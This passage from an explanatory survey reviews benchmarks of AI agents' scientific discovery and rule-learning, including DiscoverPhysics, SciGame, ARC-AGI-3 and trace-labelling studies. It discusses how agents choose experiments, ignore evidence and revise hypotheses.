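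Wiemann and colleagues describe two sessions in which Claude Opus 4.7 explored this world, differing only in the random seed that governs the model's choice of words. In the first session, the agent began by measuring across a broad range of positions and times and noticed that the velocities rose and fell. In the second round, it took measurements over much longer times to find the period. It then concluded that the force depended explicitly on time, used the tool to fit that law, checked the fit in round four and submitted the correct answer.

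The second session also began with a broad sweep, but the agent looked at the early measurements and guessed a constant force proportional to $1/r$. It chose very short times for its next experiments. In round three it asked for a fit, which failed because of an error, and in round four it measured at even shorter times. It submitted the constant law in round five, with eleven rounds unused.

The agent's guess was correct about distance, and every experiment after the first round agreed with it. The agent kept choosing experiments for which its hypothesis and the truth predicted the same result, which is also the mistake in testing only sorted strings on BBQ-Bench. The successful session was shorter, so the number of rounds does not explain the difference, which came from what the agent noticed in the first set of data.

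### Choosing experiments and explaining results

Wiemann and colleagues tested whether an agent's choice of experiments matters by adding a variant in which the software picks the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still sees the results and proposes laws, over the same number of rounds. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the experiments themselves. The open models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their choices were no more useful than random ones.

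The two best models beat random placement, which shows that their choices helped, but random placement is a weak baseline, as it was in the gene networks, so beating it does not show that an agent chooses well. Opus also kept improving as the limit rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with 2, 4 and 8 rounds, but beyond four rounds only its predictions improved, not its explanations or pass rate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

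They also had Opus 4.7 read the record of every run on the public worlds in which it or GPT-5.5 had missed the prediction threshold, and assign each failure a single main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment that separated the competing hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Code did not match the stated explanation | 5 | 0 |
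| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 3 | 0 |
| Simulation broke down when particles came close | 2 | 8 |
| Ignored warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |

In the world with invisible particles, the models never considered that such particles might exist. In one attempt, Opus measured an acceleration near the centre 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, three kinds of particle exert forces of different strengths, one of them repulsive. Both models always submitted a single strength for all three kinds. In two runs, Opus worked out from the data that the strengths differed, but then discarded this as overfitting.

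These counts are rough, since one of the two models assigned the labels and a run can fail for several reasons. They also omit the most informative runs for GPT-5.5, in which it predicted the motion well but explained it poorly. Eight of its 20 counted failures are numerical errors rather than scientific ones. For example, in four of its five runs in the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the right law but mishandled a particle that passed straight through the centre.

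The explanation score also has a weakness, because it may penalize a correct law stated in ordinary terms. In one world, the force comes from an unusual field equation that uses a fractional Laplacian. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a coefficient that the tool fitted at 0.17, and its predictions were almost perfect. The grader gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not identify the unusual equation. One version of that equation produces exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a coefficient of $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16. If the world uses that version, Qwen3.5 submitted the correct force law.

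Most of the laws are also familiar to physicists, though they don't govern everyday motion. Textbooks discuss dark matter, extra dimensions and forces that a medium screens at long range, so an agent can find the right hypothesis by going through known ideas. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they curated these worlds and that the physics is not truly new.

### The same experiment under two laws

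DiscoverPhysics does not include unaltered versions of its worlds, so its scores cannot be used to measure how much altering a law lowers an agent's performance. SciGame, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, allows this comparison because each task has two versions. One follows a published law and the other follows an altered form of it, but both have the same controls, possible measurements and wording.

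For Coulomb's law, the agent sets two charges and their separation, and the simulator returns the force. One of the alterations makes the force fall with distance instead of with the square of distance. With two charges of 5 nanocoulombs, the two laws give these forces, in micronewtons:

| Separation | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 89.9 | 44.9 |
| 10 cm | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 cm | 5.6 | 11.2 |

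A single measurement at any distance other than 10 cm can distinguish the laws. The other alterations, which apply an extra exponent or make one input change the effect of another, are harder to recognise.

Each task has three conditions. The agent receives no data, or four measurements that the researchers chose in advance, or the freedom to run its own experiments until it is confident enough to stop. When it experiments, it must state at least two hypotheses, give its confidence in each, and predict what each one implies for the next measurement. An attempt succeeds if every prediction on hidden test inputs falls within a set tolerance. The percentages below are for the 20 classic laws, with three attempts at each:

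| | Original, no data | Original, given data | Original, own experiments | Altered, given data | Altered, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 18 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 | 100 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 92 | 75 | 15 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 52 | 87 | 48 | 17 | 7 |

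With the original laws, most of these models got near-perfect scores from four measurements, because they only had to confirm a formula they knew and perhaps fill in a constant. With the altered laws, four measurements were rarely enough for any model. The strongest models then did far better when they ran their own experiments, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash did worse.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing experiments helps strong models and harms weak ones. However, the agents that experimented could also collect more data, which complicates the finding for strong models. The five OpenAI models averaged between 4 and 15 measurements when they chose their own, and GPT-6 Astra took 485 in one attempt. Astra's rise from 20 to 95 per cent may therefore be due to the number of measurements as much as to their quality.

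Comparing equal numbers of measurements suggests the opposite. On altered laws taken from recent papers, Astra succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts when the researchers gave it eight measurements, but in only 31 per cent within the first eight it chose itself. This comparison is biased against the agent's choices, because an agent given fixed data has to answer, while one with no limit can keep measuring, and any attempt that continues past the eighth measurement counts as unsolved at that point. Neither comparison isolates the choice of experiments as well as the random condition in DiscoverPhysics, which keeps the number of rounds the same.

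The decline among weaker models may also have more than one cause. An agent running experiments must follow a demanding format over many turns, and it fails if it breaks the rule about when to stop, whatever it has learned. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts when it ran its own experiments, yet its explanations scored 0.82 out of 1. The explanations apparently captured a good deal that the model failed to turn into a working formula. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models tested, graded the explanations.

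The recent papers came out between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training cutoffs, so the models should not have been trained on them. Astra still found 24 per cent of the original laws from those papers without any data, presumably because the description of an experiment makes some formulas easy to guess. When it ran its own experiments, its predictions were accurate in all attempts on the original laws and in 99 per cent of attempts on the altered ones. This is strong evidence that the agent can learn a numerical relationship it could not have recalled.

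Zhao and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the formula to match the true one exactly. Under this standard, Astra's success rate on the altered classic laws fell from 95 to 2 per cent. Strong models often fitted the data with polynomials, which predict well within the tested range but do not explain the pattern. The stricter standard is hard to meet, however, because the researchers built the altered laws from arbitrary exponents and interactions, so there may be no principle for the agent to find. Two different formulas can also agree to within the precision of the measurements.

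As in the number game, a list of candidates removed most of the difficulty. When Astra received a formula containing both the original and the altered law, with a hidden switch between them, it identified the right one after a single experiment in over 95 per cent of attempts on the recent laws. Without the formula, successful attempts at the altered laws mostly took 9 to 64 measurements.

### Games without instructions

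The agents in these simulated laboratories know their goal, which is to find a law that predicts certain measurements. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, agents must also work out what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player is "never told the objective nor provided instructions".

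Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo key and click on a cell, though many games use only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and reaching the goal of one leads to the next. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that they can block one another and that some of them pursue goals.

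The first level is deliberately easy, and a player can sometimes complete it by luck. The designers tested the later levels with up to a million random moves, which completed none of them. Progress beyond the first level therefore depends on learning something about the game.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each completed level is

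$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11 per cent. Later levels count for more. Reasoning between moves does not affect the score, so the measure resembles a count of experiments and rewards agents that learn a lot from each action. Under this scoring, an agent can make progress and still get a very low score.

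At the launch, the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. People had solved every game.

### Three ways of misunderstanding a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three patterns of failure but do not report how often each occurred.

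The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In their reasoning, they mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, among others. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its actions testing ideas from Breakout. Prior knowledge did similar harm in SciGame, but in these games the agent came up with the misleading comparison itself.

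In the remaining pattern, the model completed a level despite having a wrong theory of the game, then relied on that theory in the next level. The clearest case is Opus's replay of the game ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines. Opus recognised this layout but wrongly concluded that clicking teleported the character it was controlling. The first level could be completed despite this error, and Opus did so in 37 actions.

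The second level depended on the game's real rules, which involved pushing things and matching their shapes to the outlines. When Opus failed there, it made its theory more specific instead of treating the failure as evidence against it. Opus now believed that it had to click on each target to fill it. It never recovered, and it scored 2.04 per cent on the game.

A simple experiment on the first level might have exposed the mistake. The game lets the player switch between the characters, and a click that hands over control could easily look like teleportation. The spot where the first character stood should be empty after a teleport but still occupied after a switch. Opus had no obvious reason to check, because it had just won the level using its theory. The games are less helpful in this respect than Wason's task, where a wrong announcement was certain to be corrected.

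ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail differently. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but did not commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Advice to keep more hypotheses open might help an agent that settles on a theory too quickly, but would probably make it even harder for one like GPT-5.5 to commit. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize took its reasoning from separate runs in a mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking.

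### From under 1 per cent to 99.9

Four months later, the scores had changed completely. On the standard harness, the record rose as follows:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, called Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes the model chooses to write, not its hidden reasoning. Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built for general use. It preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens the history when it gets long, as Codex does.

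The gap between the harnesses depended on how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Even the lowest setting with the memory features beat the best result without them, so Astra's main difficulty on the standard harness was probably retaining what it had learned rather than learning it.

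This casts some doubt on the diagnoses from May, which attribute the failures to the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game, when it could retain its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard at the time had got past the game's first level. Across the benchmark, the two settings raised Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If a model notices a key's effect at step 4 but does not use it later, it may have reasoned badly, or the scaffold may have discarded the reasoning in which it interpreted the observation. Nobody has reported running GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 on the same games with these settings, so it is not known how much the scaffold contributed to their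 failures.

Chollet, as quoted by The Decoder, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings available to every customer "fair game". Special preparation can produce high scores that don't carry over to unfamiliar games. In a test before the launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so its higher score is a reasonable measure of what the complete agent can do. The standard score remains more useful for comparing models from different companies.

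In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 per cent, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

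That comparison uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so the 96 per cent figure shows that Astra beat a typical successful player, but not necessarily a very good one. At the launch, The Decoder described a tougher baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. The roughly 500 people tested were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill.

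Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Yang and colleagues had to add this check of hypothesis against data to CausaLab by hand.

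### What a solved game leaves untested

Some of the improvement may come from training on similar games. The format has been public since March 2026, so developers could have made many practice games. The scored ARC-AGI-3 games are not public, so a model cannot have memorized them, but it may have learned what kinds of rules their designers like to use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

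The check concerns a different model, and Astra's near-perfect score gives less reason to doubt that it can learn the rules of a new game. Its results in SciGame, where the task looks nothing like a video game, support the view that its ability to learn from its own experiments is fairly general. Newer results continue the trend. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news article, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter. The winner of a separate competition, in which the winning programs run offline, scored 72.56 per cent.

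ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. As in the rule-discovery games, an experimenter never has to repeat a measurement. All the relevant evidence is on the screen or a few moves away. People have already solved every game, so an agent never has to decide whether a question is worth pursuing or has an answer.

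The hidden goal adds a requirement that the other tests lack, but a limited one. Completing a level confirms that the agent has found the goal, and this happens at least six times in each game. The agent also only has to infer correctly what the game rewards, which is different from having an aim of its own.

The highest scores also come from the runs that are hardest to inspect. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so the replays show every action Astra took but only part of why it took it. In May, ARC Prize could identify the step at which Opus adopted a false theory. When a run scores 99.9 per cent with hidden reasoning, an observer can count the actions and read the notes, but cannot as easily tell whether the agent tested its ideas or happened to think of the right one first.

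## Reading the agents' records step by step

When an agent's reasoning is visible, researchers can mark where in its trace it proposed an explanation, tested it and changed its mind. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) labelled about 620 traces this way in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. The traces came from a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The team concluded that current agents carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically.

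Four of the domains mostly require following a procedure, such as simulating molten silicon or operating a real atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent must form hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the ions in a solution, or infer a hidden network of resistors from measurements.

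Three models attempted the tasks: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in structured tool calling it makes the calls through a separate channel that the software can read directly. The hypothesis tasks were hard for all three models. With ReAct, Sonnet identified the ions in 60 per cent of attempts at the easiest level and 28 per cent at the hardest. GPT-4o identified them in 6 per cent of attempts at the easiest level and none at the hardest.

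### Turning a trace into a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, in two passes. In the first pass, it labelled the steps. A hypothesis is a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise. A test is an action that seeks new scientific information, and evidence is whatever a tool returns. A judgement interprets a result instead of repeating it. A commitment is a step showing that the agent has settled on an answer the evidence doesn't fully support and won't revise it. The labeller may infer commitment from the agent's actions.

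In the second pass, Sonnet linked the steps. For example, a hypothesis can lead to a test, and evidence can inform a judgement or contradict a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues list the belief update as another kind of step, but it is a link from one hypothesis to a revised one in the labelling instructions.

In one example, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. Its hypothesis was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two identical methyl groups, which should together produce a signal from six hydrogens.

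| What the agent did or saw | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the isopropyl ester | hypothesis | |
| Simulated that ester's spectrum | test | tests the hypothesis |
| Simulation showed six hydrogens, measured spectrum showed three | evidence | result of the test |
| Concluded that "this isn't isopropyl ester" | judgement | contradicts the hypothesis |
| Decided that simulations can be wrong and that other signals fitted | judgement | |
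| Submitted the isopropyl ester | commitment | |

The graph has no link from the hypothesis to a revised one, so the software classifies the trace as a contradiction without repair. It finds such patterns by comparing each graph with a set of templates. A score for the final answer would not show that the agent had found the decisive evidence, interpreted it correctly and then explained it away. The gene-network agents also failed to use evidence they had, but probably because they had trouble working out what each fault predicted, whereas this agent already had the prediction.

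### How often agents ignored results or changed their minds

These are the main rates, as percentages of traces:

| | All | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result not taken up | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No belief update | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

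The first row counts a trace as a failure if the agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. An agent that receives 15 results and has a 93 per cent chance of using each one will still leave at least one unused in about two thirds of its traces, because $1 - 0.93^{15} \approx 0.66$. The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, even a list of files.

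This may be why GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest model in most tasks, has the lowest rate of ignored results, and Sonnet, the strongest, has the highest. Sonnet usually made more tool calls, so it had more results to overlook. The rate was also higher in the procedural domains (82 per cent) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60 per cent), as expected if many of the unused results were routine. Ríos-García and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task, partly because agents rarely ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in either kind of domain.

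In some of the 71 per cent of traces with no belief update, the agent had nothing to revise. An agent whose first hypothesis is right should keep it, and one following a procedure may not need a hypothesis. Science News describes the 26 per cent figure as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but it is also a share of all traces, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent.

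A fairer measure would count only the traces in which a contradiction arose, and the published rates allow a rough comparison. Sonnet revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 per cent. GPT-4o's figures were 21 and 24 per cent. A trace can contain both patterns, so these figures don't give an exact success rate, but they suggest that Sonnet responded to contradictions more often than the 26 per cent implies. They also suggest that models differ in how often they respond, although Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise how similar the models' reasoning is in structure.

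The 7 per cent figure may be low partly because of the order in which chemists work. A link for testing has to run from an existing hypothesis or judgement to a later test. A chemist who reads three different spectra and then proposes the one structure that fits them all has used several lines of evidence, but the scheme may record this as a hypothesis suggested by evidence. That pattern appeared in 65 per cent of traces.

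The exact rates are also uncertain because the appendix gives a second set, in which revision after refutation appears in only 4 per cent of Sonnet's traces and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and both models ignore a result in 88 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from an earlier round of labelling. Both sets show that unused results are common, but they differ widely on how often Sonnet revises after refutation.

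### How far the labels can be trusted

This scheme defines most failures as missing links. A result counts as ignored if the labeller finds nothing that the result informed, and a hypothesis counts as untested if no test is linked to it. Any link that the labeller misses can therefore make the agent look worse. The labeller is instructed to leave out a link when it is unsure, which avoids false links but misses real ones. It also reads the trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss the link between a result and the agent's much later use of it.

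One of the published examples of an ignored result is debatable for this reason. Sonnet obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one. Ríos-García and colleagues say it never used the list and guessed structures instead. But Sonnet wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on candidates with methyl ester groups, and then simulated a methyl ester. A reader could say that Sonnet did use the list, but poorly.

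The example of an untested claim also reflects a strict standard. The agent inferred several chemical groups from one spectrum and then requested a mass spectrum, which shows molecular weight, without designing a test of those groups. But a chemist might well collect another spectrum before checking the first interpretation.

To validate the labels, three experts reviewed those for 25 traces and judged whether each one was correct. Any two of them agreed with each other on 92.6 per cent of the items on average, and they agreed with Sonnet on 95.7 per cent. These figures sound reassuring, but reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

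$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each approve a random 96 per cent of the labels, they will agree on 92.3 per cent of them ($0.96^2 + 0.04^2$). The overall kappa in the study was 0.067, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version, $2p_o - 1$, which gives 0.85. They correctly point out that kappa is low whenever nearly all items fall into one category. Although a low kappa doesn't show that the labels are wrong, it does show that the experts rarely agreed on which ones were, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have caught the errors. Agreement about existing links also provides little evidence about missing ones, which matter most for the failure rates.

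Another problem is that the traces Sonnet labelled include its own. This doesn't seem to have biased the labels in its favour, since its traces have the highest rate of ignored results. A subtler risk is that a model that misses how a result bears on a hypothesis during a task will also miss it when labelling a trace. An independent model, or experts who label traces without first seeing Sonnet's answers, would be a better check.

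The study has no human comparison either. Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they didn't label any chemists' records. A chemist's notebook would probably also contain results that lead nowhere and hypotheses dropped without comment. Without a human comparison, the rates can't show that agents reason less scientifically than people do.

An agent may also change its mind without recording it. The planning-style agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) went from hypotheses to tests and evidence and back, but never stated a belief and updated it, though prompts asking for updates might have changed this. Unrecorded changes are easier to detect when the hypotheses are equations, because a reader can compare each one with the last. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), where agents had to find a hidden equation, annotators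 labelled 10,926 steps and recorded, among other things, whether each new hypothesis repeated the previous one, changed a number or changed a term.

### Supplying part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues then tested whether a good start would help. They ran agents 15 times on each task and selected tasks with success rates between 20 and 80 per cent, so that they had both successful and failed runs. They gave a new agent either the first one or two steps of an earlier run or all but the last one or two. The software repeated the earlier tool calls so that the new agent continued from a consistent state, and they did not tell the agent that the steps came from another run.

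In the procedural task of training a machine-learning model to predict a material's properties, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. In ion identification, structure elucidation and synthesis planning, success rose only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. Nearly complete failed runs reduced success to 12 per cent or less in the ion and structure tasks. In the machine-learning task, success after a failed start stayed at 40 per cent or above.

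This experiment measured success rather than reasoning patterns, and success improved sharply when agents received nearly complete successful traces. It therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the faulty reasoning patterns persist even then. A good first step unsurprisingly did little for structure elucidation, since that step is often just a request for a spectrum, which the agent would have made anyway.

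An agent that inherited a failed trace could notice that the reasoning conflicted with the data and start again, but agents rarely recovered this way in the two hypothesis-driven domains. This fits the pattern of premature commitment in the word and function games. The setup may also be partly responsible. Each agent had a fixed number of model calls, and samples in the ion task were limited, so the inherited run could have used up samples the agent needed.

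The researchers also measured reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts. In ion identification and structure elucidation, this probability fell below 5 per cent by four to six attempts. Moderate success rates are enough to explain the decline. If an agent succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding every time is about 6 per cent over four attempts and 3 per cent over five. The measure is useful to someone who needs the same answer every time, but it doesn't show that agents get worse with repetition.

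### Whether the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these problems to the language models rather than the scaffolds. They fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the task, the scaffold, the length of the tool descriptions, and the language model's knowledge and reasoning ability. They estimated knowledge and reasoning ability from separate test questions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

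The share of variance attributed to models or scaffolds depends on which ones a study compares. Ríos-García and colleagues compare three quite different models but only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model expresses its tool calls, so their study can't show that scaffolds in general matter little. They exclude planners, memory systems and teams of agents, and say that their scores indicate only what minimal scaffolds achieve. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, memory features greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score.

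The average also conceals a large effect on one model. These are the success rates in five domains at the easiest level, in per cent:

| | Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | Sonnet 4.5, tool calling | GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | GPT-OSS-120B, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion identification | 60 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Circuit inference | 73 | 73 | 20 | 47 |
| Synthesis planning | 85 | 88 | 5 | 78 |
| Surface construction | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
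| Property prediction | 73 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-OSS-120B went from complete failure to complete success at surface construction when the scaffold changed. Formatting is the likely cause, because 41 per cent of its traces contained malformed responses. The statistical model includes the scaffold's average effect but not how that effect varies between language models, so most of this difference would not appear in the 1.5 per cent.

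The step labels are similarly limited because they cover only ReAct traces. They can't show that the same reasoning patterns occur in both scaffolds, and for GPT-OSS-120B they describe the scaffold in which it often failed for reasons unrelated to science. Experts separately marked good and bad behaviour in 773 Sonnet and GPT-4o traces from both scaffolds. In those traces, behaviour usually depended more on the model than on the scaffold, but the markers don't record how hypotheses and evidence connect.

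The scaffold could have caused some of the cases in which agents ignored evidence, because it cut earlier tool results to 100 characters when a history became too long for the model.

### Right-looking results with a wrong explanation

Agents can also reach a result that looks right and then explain it wrongly. In *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) examined 28 runs in which an agent tried to rediscover a known measure from particle physics. Eulig found this kind of error in four of the 20 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and three of the eight runs by two Gemini 2.5 models.

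The agent had a simulator in which muons and electrons pass a light detector embedded in ice. It had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons, the particles of light, can distinguish the two. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a short time $W$ of the first one:

$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{number of photons with } t_i - t_{\text{first}} < W}{\text{total number of photons}}$$

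With $W$ set to one nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres away, the average was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. All five runs reproduced the result when Eulig gave Opus this formula and the physics behind it, but when he gave it only the question, none of the five runs found a timing measure that worked at every distance.

Three of those five runs used a similar but flawed measure that counted photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time range, rather than in a fixed time window. At 10 metres this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, a clear separation. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper early burst of light, but the fixed window shows the opposite.

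To see what went wrong, suppose nearly all of an electron's photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one arrives after 100. The first quarter of the range of arrival times is then 25 nanoseconds long and contains almost all the photons. If a muon's last photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter is only 5 nanoseconds long and contains a smaller share of them. Electron events produced about eight times as many photons at this distance, so they were more likely to include a late one. At 25 metres, where both particles produced few photons, the difference disappeared.

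Eulig's prompt included a false claim that electrons have the higher early share. All five agents that received this prompt rejected the claim after looking at their data. The agent in the fourth Opus run then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by saying that the muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An agent that abandons a false belief it was given may therefore still fail to check an explanation it came up with itself.

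Eulig proposes a simple check for such errors, which is to use the explanation to predict the result in a condition the agent didn't use to support it, and see whether the prediction holds. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that arrival times always spread more for electrons, but in its own data they spread more for muons at 20 and 25 metres. The check caught four of the seven cases. The other three required a comparison with the known good measure, which would not exist in a real discovery. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven cases doesn't show how well the checks would work on new runs.

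The study is small, and Eulig classified every run himself from the final reports. An earlier abstract of *Position* on the conference's site lists four Gemini cases instead of three. The difference may be a run that he now classifies separately because its result didn't hold up in its own data. In the three Opus runs with the flawed window, the affected measure was not the agent's main recommendation. The findings show that such errors occur, but not how often.

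### What a written record can establish

Eulig's method compares what an agent claims with the numbers it obtained. This gives it an advantage over labelling each step, because it can detect a contradiction between the two even if the written explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its choice.

Other conclusions from traces depend more on whether the written reasoning affects what the agent does. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In other work, researchers at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task did not fall. When an agent chooses its next experiment, it may therefore ignore a hypothesis it wrote down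 or rely heavily on one it didn't.

These studies concern text that a model writes before it answers. An agent's trace also records tool calls and their results, which are reliable evidence of what happened, regardless of what the model was computing. For example, the trace can show that an agent tested only sorted strings, or submitted an ester that its own simulation contradicted. The trace is less reliable as evidence of why the agent did so, or of whether it considered an alternative.

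Traces are most useful for finding where an agent went wrong, since a score shows only that it failed. An agent that never ran a discriminating experiment needs help choosing experiments, while one that ran it and dismissed the result needs help revising its hypotheses. To show that the labelled failures matter for success, researchers would also have to check whether runs with an ignored result fail more often than other runs by the same model on the same task. Ríos-García and colleagues instead report the rates of these failures by model and domain.

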